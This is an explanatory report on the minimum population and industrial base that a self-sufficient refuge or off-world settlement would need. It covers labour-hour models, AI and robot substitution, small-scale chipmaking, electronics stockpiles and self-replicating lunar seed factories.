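Salotti puts the time available at 31.25% of the year, or 5,152 hours per person, and reports that 110 settlers are enough. But based on the paper's printed tables, a settlement of 110 would be about 1,600 hours short per person, and it would need 249 people to have enough time.

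The mistake seems to be in the hours available for work. Salotti assumes that sleeping, eating and washing take 10 hours out of 24, or 41.7% of the time, and then removes a quarter of what is left to allow for children and others who cannot work fully. But Salotti's figure for working time, 31.25%, is three quarters of the 41.7%, when it should be three quarters of the remaining 58.3%. That would be 43.75%, or 7,213 hours, which lowers the minimum to 93 people.

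So 110 is not the model's minimum under either reading, but 110 people would have enough time once the available hours are corrected. The tables are probably the ones Salotti used, because they put 47% of the work in the social category and the paper reports about half. An answer of roughly a hundred therefore holds if the guesses behind it are right. If the sharing exponent for energy and industry were 0.5, which is well within Salotti's range, instead of 0.6, the minimum would rise from 93 to 154.

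Totals also don't show whether a settlement can cover jobs that can't wait. Staffing one post day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year. Turyshev calculates that this requires 4.87 people, each working 1,800 hours a year after leave, training and absence. If three quarters of 110 settlers can work, they could cover about 17 such posts, with no one left for other work.

### The case for a million

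Salotti's totals also barely account for skill. They imply that a single person could mine ore, refine metal, make chemicals and manufacture solar cells if they had about eight times as many hours. Nobody has all that knowledge, and some processes involve several tasks that must be done at the same time. The sharing factor accounts for the benefits of specialisation but not for whether there are enough specialists.

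Handmer (2018), in *How To Industrialize Mars*, instead bases the population estimate on what the settlement must make. A thousand people could make almost anything given enough time, but an independent city must replace everything it relies on at least as fast as those things wear out. Handmer wants the city to make its own computers and rockets too, and estimates that this would take more than a million people. The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin, whose work Handmer reviews, expected industrial independence to require millions of people and many centuries.

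To support the estimate, Handmer checked which of the 30 most populous countries could make all their own aircraft, turbines, computer parts, large ships and rockets. Only six qualified. The smallest was South Korea, with 51 million people, and it counted only as part of a larger East Asian bloc. Iran, North Korea and Cuba have strong political reasons to become self-sufficient but have not managed it. Self-sufficiency would be harder still on Mars, because people there would also have to make the air they breathe.

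A typical semiconductor plant employs 2,000 people, according to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024). That is 18 times the population of Salotti's entire settlement, and the plant still buys its machines, chemicals and spare parts from other companies.

Countries such as South Korea are an imperfect guide to how many people a settlement needs. South Korea imports goods because that is cheaper than making them, so its trade does not show what it could make for itself in an emergency. Much of its workforce also makes things that a refuge could do without. Handmer admits that the estimate of a million people involves "some hand waving" and expects better manufacturing to reduce it, perhaps to below tens of thousands.

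Much of the gap between 110 and a million people comes from the list of goods each settlement must make. Salotti's settlers live more simply than people in any rich country today and rebuild modern industry over centuries, while Handmer's city keeps modern industry from the start. Salotti's shorter list is enough for a refuge if it keeps people alive. Solar cells and spacesuits are the doubtful items, since Salotti accepts that they will be difficult to make without modern tools.

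A small settlement would also struggle to pass on its skills. If people live to 75 and the population stays level, a settlement of 110 has about three births every two years. If it has a hundred trades and each person learns only one, training a successor for every trade would take nearly 70 years, longer than most careers. Everyone would therefore need to learn several trades, and one accident could kill the only person who knew a particular job. A settlement of 1,000 has about 13 births a year, which would make succession easier. Hein and colleagues list the population needed to preserve essential knowledge for generations as unknown.

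Rare events add to the skills a settlement needs. Turyshev points out that a medical condition affecting one person in a thousand each year is almost certain to occur within a decade among 1,000 residents. Among 110 residents, the chance is still about two in three. A small settlement needs a surgeon nearly as much as a larger one does, but its surgeon gets much less practice.

### Letting AI supply the expertise

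AI could help most by supplying expertise. Even Handmer's Mars city would rely heavily on experts on Earth, because keeping a worker on Mars might cost $10 million a year at first. Handmer would leave design, software and fault-finding to people on Earth wherever possible. In the evening, a builder on Mars could describe a tool they lacked, and by morning they could have a 3D-printed version that engineers on Earth had designed and tested overnight.

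A refuge would lose those engineers in the disaster it was built to survive. Besides tracing faults, an AI system on the refuge's own computers could design a part to fit the available metal or teach a teenager to weld. The settlement would then need fewer experts in each subject, and a sudden death would be less likely to deprive it of a whole trade.

In October 2026 Turyshev reviewed what AI systems had done in space and found evidence only for narrow jobs, such as flight control by a learned controller tested on the International Space Station. How well AI handled wider maintenance decisions depended on the application. AI systems on Earth can already advise on a much wider range of subjects, but a settlement would still need measuring instruments, medicines and spare parts. It would also need a supply of chips, because the advice would stop when the computers wore out.

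### Giving the work to robots

A surgeon or a mechanic needs hands as well as knowledge. Robots could supply some of them, and Salotti's model gives a rough idea of how many people that might save. These results use the corrected 7,213 hours:

| What the robots do | Minimum settlers for the work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 |
| Half of the energy, industry and building work | 45 |
| All of it, with no human upkeep | 10 |

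The last row is a limit, since every machine needs upkeep. But it shows that good robots could reduce the number of workers a settlement needs to far below the number of parents it needs for genetic reasons. A settlement of 1,000 would then have plenty of people for teaching, medicine and repairs.

Robots also add work that Salotti's settlers don't have. Salotti notes that vehicles, computers and robots usually last about ten years, and asks whether they would save more time than people would spend making and maintaining them. The model assumes there are none, so it doesn't answer that question. A settlement with robots must make motors, bearings, batteries and sensors, or store enough to last. Making each part requires its own materials and machines, so a robot can reduce the hours in one row of the table but add several new rows.

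Handmer doubted in 2018 that full automation was the cheapest way to build a city, and called an entirely automated industry science fiction. A person with a $26 cordless drill can line it up, notice when something is wrong and clear a jam, whereas NASA's $2 billion Curiosity rover once lost the use of its drill for about a year. He expected scarce labour to push automation on Mars close to its limits, with people handling whatever was new or had gone wrong. Machines there would need about a hundred times less maintenance than similar ones on Earth.

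Very large habitats may be impossible to maintain without robots. Hein and colleagues cite estimates that a starship carrying 100,000 people or more would need between one part replaced every 20 seconds and three parts replaced every second. A human crew could not keep up, so they conclude that the ship would need an automated repair system run by advanced AI. A refuge for 1,000 people would have far fewer parts to replace, but also far fewer people to do the work.

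### How reliable are the robots?

The robots with the best record do jobs that people have prepared for them. Dextre, a robot outside the International Space Station, swaps batteries of about 100 kilograms, but operators on the ground control it and engineers designed the batteries for removal. In tests on Earth, three robots from NASA's ARMADAS project used identical blocks to assemble a structure a few metres across. According to Turyshev, that took about 100 hours of operation over several weeks.

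NASA also planned a mission, OSAM-1, to send a robot to service a satellite that was not designed to be serviced. It cancelled the mission after problems with cost, schedule and technology. Turyshev treats this as a sign of how hard it is to repair equipment that was not designed for it, and regards robots' ability to take equipment apart and rebuild it without human help as unproven.

Turyshev recommends specialised arms, crawlers and gantries over humanoid robots for repeated jobs. That suits a large construction site better than a village of 1,000, which has a few leaking valves, a jammed door and a broken loom, and no room for a special machine for each. A general-purpose robot would be most valuable in the village, but success in laying identical blocks is weak evidence that it could do such varied repairs for years.

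How often robots need help could matter more than how fast they work. In one of Turyshev's examples, 100 robots each get stuck once a day. If a person takes half an hour to fix each problem, the fleet needs 50 hours of attention a day, or about ten full-time workers. If each fix takes five minutes, fewer than two workers are enough. Operators on Earth could do some of this work for robots on the Moon, but a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and after a catastrophe there might be no operators left on Earth.

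Robots that repaired each other would reduce the burden further. Turyshev considers two robots that each fail once in five years on average. If their faults are independent, cutting the repair time from two days to six hours makes it eight times rarer for both to be broken at once. But if a software error or a broken charging station also disabled both once in a thousand years, the faster repairs would make it only 1.36 times rarer. A settlement that replaced half its workers with copies of the same robot could lose all the robots on the same day, so it would need people who could still do the essential work by hand.

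## Can a small, isolated community make its own electronics?

A settlement can use robots and AI in place of workers only as long as it can replace their chips. A small settlement could probably learn to make simple chips like those of the early 1970s, although the people who have made such chips on a small scale bought their wafers and most of their chemicals. It could not make the processors that run today's AI systems, but it could bring a large supply of both kinds because chips weigh very little.

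### From sand to a working chip

A chip is a piece of very pure silicon that carries tiny switches, called transistors, and the wires that connect them. Silicon is plentiful in sand and in the rocks of the Moon and Mars, but it is hard to purify and then pattern precisely.

| Step | What the makers do | Main materials and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Purification | Strip the oxygen from quartz, turn the crude silicon into a liquid compound, distil it and recover silicon with about one foreign atom in a billion | Carbon, hydrogen chloride, hydrogen; arc furnace, distillation columns |
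| Crystal growth | Melt the silicon at 1,414°C, slowly pull out a single crystal, then slice and polish it into wafers | Argon, pure quartz crucibles; crystal puller, wire saw, polisher |
| Lithography | Coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film (photoresist), expose a pattern on it and wash away the unwanted parts | Photoresist, developer; coater, exposure machine |
| Etching | Remove the material that the film leaves bare | Hydrofluoric acid or fluorine gases; acid baths or plasma chamber |
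| Doping | Add atoms that change how the silicon conducts | Boron, phosphorus; furnace or ion implanter |
| Wiring and packaging | Deposit metal, cut up the wafer, attach fine wires, seal each chip and test it | Aluminium or copper, gold wire, resin or ceramic; vacuum chamber, wire bonder |

Makers repeat the middle steps for each layer of the chip, and errors accumulate. If every step has a 99% chance of leaving a chip undamaged, about half the chips will work after 66 steps, but only about one in 23,000 will work after 1,000 steps. A workshop that can make simple chips may therefore be unable to make complex ones.

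*Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) considers most designs for self-copying space probes much more complex than habitats for living things, partly because the probes need semiconductors. Making semiconductors requires very hot furnaces followed by sterile, tightly controlled conditions.

The chemicals also need their own factories. The Moon has little carbon, which is in photoresist and most solvents. *Lunar Demandite* (Ellery, 2022) lists the halogens among the Moon's most notable shortages, and chipmakers use two of them, fluorine and chlorine, for etching and purification. A lunar settlement would have to import these substances and recycle them almost perfectly. Mars is better supplied, with carbon dioxide in its air and chlorine salts in its soil.

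### The industry behind a leading chip

The consulting firm IBS estimates that a cutting-edge chip factory would cost $28 billion, Reyes reports in *A Cutting-Edge Chip Fab Costs $28 Billion*. The factory would process 50,000 wafers a month and take three to five years to build.

The most demanding machines in chipmaking print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Winston explains in the newsletter *Frontier* that the light bounces about eleven times and loses at least 30% of its strength each time. At most about 2% of the light (0.7^11) reaches the wafer.

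Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV lithography machines. Each has about 80,000 parts, according to *EUV system assembly*, a photo report on Optics.org. The newest type costs $380 million, weighs about 150 tonnes and ships in 250 crates (Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*). ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a total of 5,100 suppliers. That figure covers the whole company, so fewer suppliers contribute to any one machine, but it excludes the suppliers' own suppliers.

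Even a rich country finds it hard to join this industry. Japan is backing Rapidus, the first new leading-edge chipmaker in decades. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the company had a prototype and a running extreme ultraviolet machine, but no customer had committed to buying in volume. A refuge would not need customers, but it would still need the machines, the materials, and people or software able to find out why a batch had failed.

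### Chips from a garage

Older chip designs take far less to make. In 2018 Sam Zeloof, a high school senior, made a six-transistor chip in his parents' garage in New Jersey. The process used four masks, or pattern templates, and took 66 steps over twelve hours, according to Hackaday (2018).

For his next chip, the Z2, Zeloof used features 10 micrometres wide, the same scale as Intel's first processor, from 1971. Zeloof writes in *Second IC* that each chip had 100 transistors and one piece of silicon held 1,200 in total, though news reports described a chip with more than 1,000. Of the first 15 chips, at least one worked completely, and at least two more had about 80% of their transistors working. The chips were test arrays rather than computers, but Zeloof had made good transistors with impure chemicals and no clean room.

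Zeloof still relied on industry for the hardest parts. He bought wafers, at $45 for 25, that a factory had already coated with an insulating layer and a second layer of silicon. This let him avoid several harsh cleaning chemicals and silane, a toxic and explosive gas. Photoresist can cost $8,000 a gallon, and suppliers would not ship it to a private address. He spent about two weeks trying to make his own from a cinnamon-like compound but did not finish. He also used an electron microscope and a donated machine for attaching the gold wires, according to Electropages' *Sam Zeloof’s 1000 transistor DIY chip* (2021).

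Japan's Minimal Fab is a more professional version of the same idea. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) describes tools 29 centimetres wide and 1.44 metres high that process half-inch wafers. The wafers stay sealed off from people, so the factory needs no clean room. A production line starts at $5.8 million, according to SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020), and fits in the area of about two tennis courts.

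The best evidence that a small settlement could operate a small-volume chip production system comes from Japan's space agency, JAXA. *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) reports that one of the agency's circuit engineers used the equipment to make a working chip with about 1,000 transistors. The machines were fully automatic and required no special skills. That would help a settlement with too few specialists, but someone would still have to repair a system that 140 companies and organisations developed. The settlement would also need photoresist and developer, and slides from AIST, the Japanese institute that built the system, list commercial products for both. Each wafer has less than a 500th of the area of a standard 300-millimetre wafer, but that matters little to a village that needs a few hundred controllers a year.

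Zeloof's garage work eventually reached features of about 300 nanometres, roughly the industry's level in the mid-1990s. Fab2, the American company he founded with the chip designer Jim Keller, wants to mass-produce small chip factories. It makes its own pumps, valves and vacuum chambers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. Its machines draw patterns with a beam of electrons, a method that needs no masks but is very slow.

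Fab2 would be the most relevant project for a settlement if it succeeded, because it covers the tools as well as the chips. But it has published no yields or process specifications, as Reyes notes, and its size is in doubt. The company describes a site of 120,000 square feet in Austin and another in nearby Lockhart. *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, says that Texas filings show only a much smaller warehouse conversion and that a Lockhart official said Fab2 had no plant there.

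Work in space is at an earlier stage. *Six Hypotheses for Accelerating the Lunar Economy* (2024) suggests that the Moon's weak gravity could help in growing silicon wafers more than 400 millimetres across, but does not demonstrate this. The British company Space Forge launched a test satellite in June 2025 and hopes to grow semiconductor crystals in orbit. It plans to bring them back to Earth for processing, so success would not make anyone in space less dependent on Earth.

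Solar cells are much simpler than computer chips but still difficult to make off Earth. The Moon has more than 90% of the materials needed, but cells made there might turn only 5–10% of sunlight into electricity, against about 25% for good thin-film cells, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024).

### Vacuum tubes from lunar material

Ellery proposes replacing chips entirely with vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors. In a vacuum tube, a hot wire gives off electrons and a metal grid controls their flow. Ellery would make the tubes from nickel, tungsten, fused silica glass and kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt that keeps the seal tight because it expands with heat at about the same rate as glass. Electronics would make up 12% of a spacecraft's mass in this plan.

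Tungsten is the scarcest ingredient. It makes up about 0.3 parts per million of lunar highland rock, so extracting a kilogram would take at least 3,300 tonnes of rock. Ellery would therefore rather get it from the remains of metallic asteroids and use it only for essential parts such as vacuum tube filaments. The paper is an inventory of materials and does not yet cover how natural impurities would affect the metals.

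The larger problem is that tubes can do so little computing. The 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer, is a convenient measure because hobbyists have rebuilt it from separate parts. Their version, *The MOnSter 6502*, uses 3,218 transistors and 1,019 resistors for the working circuit. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, drew about 150 kilowatts and lost a tube roughly every two days. If one tube replaced each transistor and performed as ENIAC's did, a tube-based 6502 would draw about 27 kilowatts and fail about every 11 days.

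Vacuum tubes could still run radios, amplifiers and simple controls, but not a capable AI system. Tubes better than ENIAC's would last longer. For many jobs, a settlement might do better with no electronics at all. For example, a float valve can keep a water tank full for decades.

### A fifty-year stockpile

The easiest way round chipmaking is to bring spares. Engineers measure a chip's reliability in failures per billion hours of use. Suppose a settlement of 1,000 people has 100,000 ordinary chips running all the time, each weighing 5 grams, and that the failure rate is 100 per billion hours. Over fifty years, or 438,000 hours, it would lose

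100,000 × 438,000 × 100 / 1,000,000,000 = 4,380 chips.

Those spares would weigh 22 kilograms. That estimate is too optimistic, because old chips wear out faster and the equipment around them breaks. Spares also deteriorate in storage. Damp gets into plastic cases, metal contacts tarnish, and flash memory slowly loses its data.

A more cautious plan would replace every chip after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years and assume that 2% of the remaining spares spoil each year. The settlement would then need

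100,000 × (e^0.2 + e^0.4 + e^0.6 + e^0.8) ≈ 676,000 chips.

The chips would weigh 3.4 tonnes. Finished circuit boards would be more practical and, at 200 grams for every ten chips, would weigh about 13.5 tonnes, or 13.5 kilograms per resident. By comparison, replacing the losses from a life-support system as good as Lunar Palace 1 would take about 3.3 tonnes of supplies per person in only thirty years. The failure and spoilage rates are assumptions, but electronics would still be a small part of the cargo if the real rates were several times higher.

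Some evidence suggests that chips can last this long. The space probe Voyager 1 had been flying for 46 years when a failed memory chip garbled its data in 2023, and engineers fixed the problem by moving software to other parts of the memory. But Voyager's chips date from the 1970s, and the much finer wires in modern chips may wear out sooner. A hidden flaw could also ruin a whole batch. A careful settlement would buy from several makers and keep its stock cold, dry and shielded from radiation.

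Once the occupants of a refuge on Earth could go outside, they could also salvage spare chips from billions of abandoned machines, whereas settlers on Mars would have only the chips they brought.

### What AI adds to the list

A settlement run by AI needs powerful processors, large amounts of fast memory, several copies of the AI software, and steady power and cooling. Each robot also needs its own computer. The settlement also needs printed manuals and residents who can take over by hand when its computers fail.

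Small factories cannot supply these processors. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Matching the transistor count of a chip with 20 billion would take 20 million of the chips that JAXA made, or about 6,000 of Intel's mid-1990s Pentium processors, and those would be far slower and use far more power.

AI processors also fail more often than the ordinary chips in the stockpile example. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in processors or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days. The training used 16,384 Nvidia processors, so that rate is equivalent to about 9% of them failing each year. This figure probably overstates permanent failures, since some processors work again after a restart.

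Suppose the settlement runs 20 servers, each of which has eight processors, weighs 130 kilograms and draws 10 kilowatts. At Meta's failure rate, it would need 90 replacement servers over fifty years. If 2% of the spares spoiled each year, it would have to bring about 155, weighing 20 tonnes. The AI's spares would therefore weigh more than those for all the other electronics, but a settlement could still ship them.

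The stockpile only postpones the problem. A settlement that relied on AI for those fifty years might raise few people who could do the work without it. When the last processors failed, the settlement would need either new ones from Earth or its own advanced chip industry. A settlement that used AI less would need only simple controllers, which a small factory might make. Relying on AI could therefore reduce the number of people a settlement needs but prolong its dependence on Earth.

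### Could AI find simpler methods?

AI could design easier ways to make chips. The shortcuts Zeloof used as a student show that such methods exist, at least for simple circuits. AI could search through far more combinations of materials and steps than he could. It could also improve software so that a useful AI model ran on older hardware.

So far, the evidence is more about designing chips than making them. Developing an advanced AI chip can cost more than $500 million before the first one ships. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the ten largest semiconductor companies already use design software from the startup Normal Computing. The company has also used the software to prepare its own prototype chip for manufacture. This shows that AI can reduce the work of specialist designers, but conventional factories still make the resulting chips.

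Nanotronics, an American company, proposes small chip factories that trucks could deliver in sections, with AI software automating some of the engineering (3DTested's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities*). The factories would make power switches for data centres and electric vehicles. A settlement would need similar parts for its motors, but much more complex ones for its AI.

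Another startup, Substrate, raised more than $100 million to build its own lithography machines. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* sceptically described its achievement as part of one process step among thousands. Even with a simpler exposure machine, a settlement would have to produce the wafers, gases and photoresist.

AI progress could change this quickly, but any new manufacturing process has to work in a real furnace with real impurities. Earth is the best place to develop it, because laboratories there can order a missing chemical and try again the next day. The most relevant test for a refuge would be to seal off a small chip factory with only rock, air, water and power, and see whether it could replace its own controllers.

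## Could a small robotic factory copy itself and grow into an industry?

Logic and physics allow a factory to copy itself, but nobody has yet built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw rock. Engineers use the term "seed factory" for a small set of machines sent to a site to make more machines from local material. If one worked, a settlement could land a few tonnes of equipment and end up with thousands of tonnes. The main designs differ mostly in how they deal with the parts the factory can't make.

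### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the 1940s. A common objection was that such a machine would need a complete description of itself. Because the description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

Von Neumann's solution was to use one blueprint in two ways. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a constructor follows the blueprint to build a new machine, a copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller determines when each one acts. The new machine receives its own copy of the blueprint and can repeat the process.

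NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, describes a physical version of a self-copying machine. The machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks it against its instructions and throws it back if it is the wrong one. But the parts are supplied to it and are already complex. At the extreme, a robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could be said to reproduce. A better test is closure, the share of its own parts, by mass or by number, that a factory can make.

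### NASA's lunar seed

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the factory design from the summer study. A 100-tonne seed lands on the Moon, spends a year unpacking, and then makes 100 tonnes of its own components every year. Paving robots melt the soil into slabs of basalt for a platform 120 metres across. Mining robots dig up regolith, the loose dust and broken rock on the surface. Other machines extract the useful elements, cast and cut parts, and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed needs about 1.7 megawatts, with estimates ranging from 0.47 to 11.5. Freitas and Zachary chose the mass and the copying time as trial values and call their figures crude.

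They were more precise about raw materials. For each element n, they calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of itself:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the factory, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which is set at 93%. If an element makes up 1% of the factory but only 0.01% of the soil, Rₙ is about 108. The scarcest element determines how much the robots have to dig, because they can extract the others from the same soil.

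A factory built from 18 common elements would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, while one that used all 84 elements in American industry would need 2,984. Every design in the study passed 90% closure with 14 kilograms of soil or less per kilogram of factory, so nearly all the extra digging is for the last few per cent. The study therefore suggests importing 5% to 10% of the mass as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put closure at 90% to 96%, but for factories not meant to copy themselves.

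### What the missing 4% costs

A factory that doubles in mass every year grows by a factor of 2ⁿ in n years. A one-tonne factory would reach 1,024 tonnes after ten years and pass 100,000 tonnes during the seventeenth year.

The forecasts depend heavily on how the building work is scheduled. Freitas and Zachary calculate that annual output after ten years would be about 51,000 tonnes if each seed built its own copy alone, and about a million tonnes if every new machine immediately helped to build the next one. Neither growth rate can last, because a spreading factory eventually runs short of room or easily reached ore.

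Imports grow as fast as the factory does. With closure c, an industry of mass M contains (1 − c) × M of imported parts. At 96% closure, an industry of 100,000 tonnes therefore needs

0.04 × 100,000 = 4,000 tonnes

from Earth. Half of that would have to arrive in the final year, when the industry grew from 50,000 tonnes to 100,000. If Earth sent only 10 tonnes a year, the factory could add 250 tonnes a year however fast its machines worked. It could add nothing once the shipments stopped.

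Closure by mass can also overstate how close a design is to copying itself. A factory that makes 96% of a robot's mass but none of its bearings can't make a working robot.

Such gaps are hard to close because each new machine has parts of its own. Suppose making each part requires, on average, r new parts that are not yet on the list. If r is below 1, a list of N parts eventually grows to N / (1 − r). At r = 0.5, a thousand parts become two thousand, and at 0.9 they become ten thousand. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Earth's economy as a whole achieves closure, but Freitas and Zachary say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

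### Metzger's crude machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with a factory that can't copy itself. Its first machines, which are modern and light, make a second set that is cruder and heavier. Each later stage makes better machines, roughly repeating the path from eighteenth-century industry to today's.

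| Stage | What it adds | What Earth still sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells | Complete machines |
| 2 | More output from cruder machines, 2.5 times as heavy | Robots and boxes of electronics |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber and simple electrical components | Robots and boxes of electronics |
| 3 | Circuit boards and robot frames; machines 1.5 times as heavy as the originals | Chips, motors, cameras and sensors |
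| 4 | Dust-free buildings and machines for printing chips | 5% of electronics |
| 5 | Its own chips and complete robots | 1% of electronics |
| 6 | Everything it needs | Nothing |

The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes. It includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. If the factory pauses often enough to halve its average output, it needs only 12 tonnes landed from Earth in all, and it grows to 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots on the Moon. At full speed, it needs 41 tonnes from Earth and can reach 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues give a total time of about 20 years, although their main calculations put the stages only two years apart.

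Chips are the reason to aim for full closure. Electronics make up about 5% of the first set's mass. If that share stayed the same, an industry of 40,000 tonnes would contain about 2,000 tonnes of electronics.

The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. Metzger and colleagues assume that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but the commercial machines they looked at made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the commercial speed a stage could take ten years, so they suggest printing moulds and casting most of the parts. They also assume that the factory runs for 70% of each lunar month, which requires a site near a pole with almost constant sunlight. At 40%, growth falls by more than a factor of ten. If the robots take three times as long with assembly, the project needs either 83 tonnes landed from Earth or another six to eight years.

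The tonnage is also a poor guide to the price. Metzger and colleagues leave out the cost of developing the machines and paying people on Earth to operate them. Morris (2016) reports in *Yes, We Can Build Industry in Space* that Metzger later estimated the price at 3% to 12% of NASA's annual budget for three decades. With a budget of about $19 billion a year, the total would be $17 billion to $70 billion.

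For a refuge, the timing matters as much as the cost, because Earth supplies the operators, technical knowledge and electronics until the last stages. A catastrophe in the tenth year would leave the Moon with a half-finished industry that couldn't replace its own chips.

### Ellery's motors and vacuum tubes

Alex Ellery, the engineer who proposed vacuum tubes in place of chips, would simplify the whole factory. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), he imagines a one-tonne seed that costs $2 billion to land. If each machine makes two more and keeps working, the number triples each generation, reaching 2,187 after seven generations and about 1.6 million after thirteen. Spread over a thousand copies, the landing cost falls from $2 million a kilogram to $2,000, and over a million copies to $2.

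That is a good illustration of exponential growth but a poor estimate of cost, because it leaves out development, repairs and imported supplies. The proposed seed factory has also become heavier. In *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread* (2021), Ellery's example was a 10-tonne factory that would cost $7.5 billion to launch.

Ellery treats the electric motor as the key component, because lathes, drills, pumps, excavators and 3D printers are largely arrangements of motors. The rest of the design uses as few materials and processes as possible.

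| Part | Main materials | Tests reported in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and tools | Iron and steel, with tungsten for cutting tools | A printer that makes its own plastic parts, but not metal ones |
| Motors | Silicon steel, nickel-iron alloy wire, silicone plastic | A working motor with a layered core; printed steel layers for another core |
| Control circuits | Nickel, tungsten and glass for vacuum tubes | A circuit of two artificial neurons that steered a small robot round obstacles |
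| Sensors | Quartz for force, selenium for light | Load sensors on a rover that measured the properties of sand |
| Heat and power | Mirrors or glass lenses, heat-to-electricity converters, flywheels | Design only |

The iron comes from ilmenite, a common lunar mineral, and the nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium come from the remains of metallic asteroids. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, so Ellery would import salt from Earth and recycle it. Withholding the salt would also stop the machines from copying themselves out of control. But a refuge that has to survive without Earth can't rely on Earth to supply or withhold salt, so it would need its own store or a source on the Moon.

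### What have engineers built?

The motor shows how much work a single part can take. Ellery's team first tried driving it with wires that shrink when heated, but the printed plastic parts rubbed together too much. A metal version turned, but only about once a second because the wires had to cool between pulls. The team then returned to a conventional motor, which worked far better but needed wire wound round a bobbin and several assembly steps.

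Printing has since improved. *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication* (2025) reports an open-source printer that can make its own motors, solenoids, memory and control elements. The printed solenoids, which are coils that move a rod when current flows through them, delivered about 108 microjoules, compared with 99 for commercial ones. This is progress in closure by number of parts, but a printer of this type melts filament that somebody else has to make.

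Robots have also assembled other robots. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment at Columbia University with identical modules that join magnetically. Each module had two motors, a battery and a small computer. A person steered a five-module robot to pick up five loose modules one by one. These folded up to form a copy of the first robot, and the two pulled apart. A three-module design did the same.

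The team supplied every module ready-made, so the robot's closure by mass was zero. The operator also navigated for the robot, deciding each step and turn. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each design and have not tested whether the offspring can make a third robot. The experiment is good evidence that von Neumann's assembly step works with real hardware, but not that robots can make the parts.

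Much of this field still works under such favourable conditions. Wyder and Bae (2025), in *Exploring environment exploitation for self-reconfiguration in modular robotics*, write that researchers have long focused on perfecting the modules themselves, which largely confines the robots to sterile laboratories. A lunar factory would have to cope with loose rock, tangled cables and parts that don't quite fit.

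### Wear, dust and copying errors

A factory grows only if it makes machines faster than they wear out. If it takes T years to produce its own mass and its machines last L years, its growth rate at any moment is

1/T − 1/L.

If machines last ten years, a factory that reproduces its mass in one year grows by 90% a year. A factory that needs ten years to reproduce its mass, as one might in a stage with slow printers, never grows. Metzger and colleagues allow for machines wearing out by retiring most of them after each stage, but they do not directly model the failure of solar cells.

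Lunar dust will probably shorten the machines' lives. It is sharp and sticks to surfaces, so it can grind down bearings and seals. Ellery excludes the problem because it affects all lunar equipment. That is reasonable in a study of materials, but it leaves the machines' lifetime unknown. Metzger and colleagues allocate 80 tonnes of construction equipment and 10 tonnes of metal for dust-free laboratories, which would protect chipmaking but not the excavators outside.

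Good measurement and a way to reject bad parts can limit the errors that build up as a factory copies itself. Software can check and correct a digital blueprint, so the thousandth copy can be identical to the original. Errors in physical parts are harder to control. If a lathe makes a slightly crooked lathe, the next one may be worse, and errors that grew by 20% a generation would be nearly 11 times as large after thirteen generations. But a tool can make something more accurate than itself. For example, machinists can produce three very flat plates without starting from a flat one, by repeatedly comparing the plates in pairs and scraping off the high spots.

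A self-copying factory could also keep growing even if some copies fail. If one copy in five didn't work, a factory that would otherwise double each year would grow 357-fold in ten years instead of 1,024-fold. A flaw in the shared design is much more dangerous, because every copy would have it and all of them might fail at about the same age.

Assembly may be harder than making the parts. Metzger and colleagues assume that one robot needs four to eight weeks to assemble an average machine, and their machines include chemical plants and other robots. No experiment described here has demonstrated anything close to that. Designers can make assembly easier with fewer kinds of parts and with joints that line themselves up. They can also choose processes that are easy to copy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes Gregory Chirikjian's design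 for a lunar factory that relies on casting. Castings can serve as moulds for more castings, whereas a factory that shaped metal with lasers would have to make lasers to copy itself.

### Where would the power come from?

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) asks what traces alien self-copying machines might have left on the Moon, and bases the answer on an updated version of the lunar factory. Each fully grown module weighs 20 tonnes and needs about 2 megawatts of electricity, which a solar array 100 metres on each side would produce at 15% efficiency in full sunlight.

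| Design | Mass | Electric power | Power per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzger and colleagues, first set | 7.7 tonnes | 64 kilowatts | 8 kilowatts |
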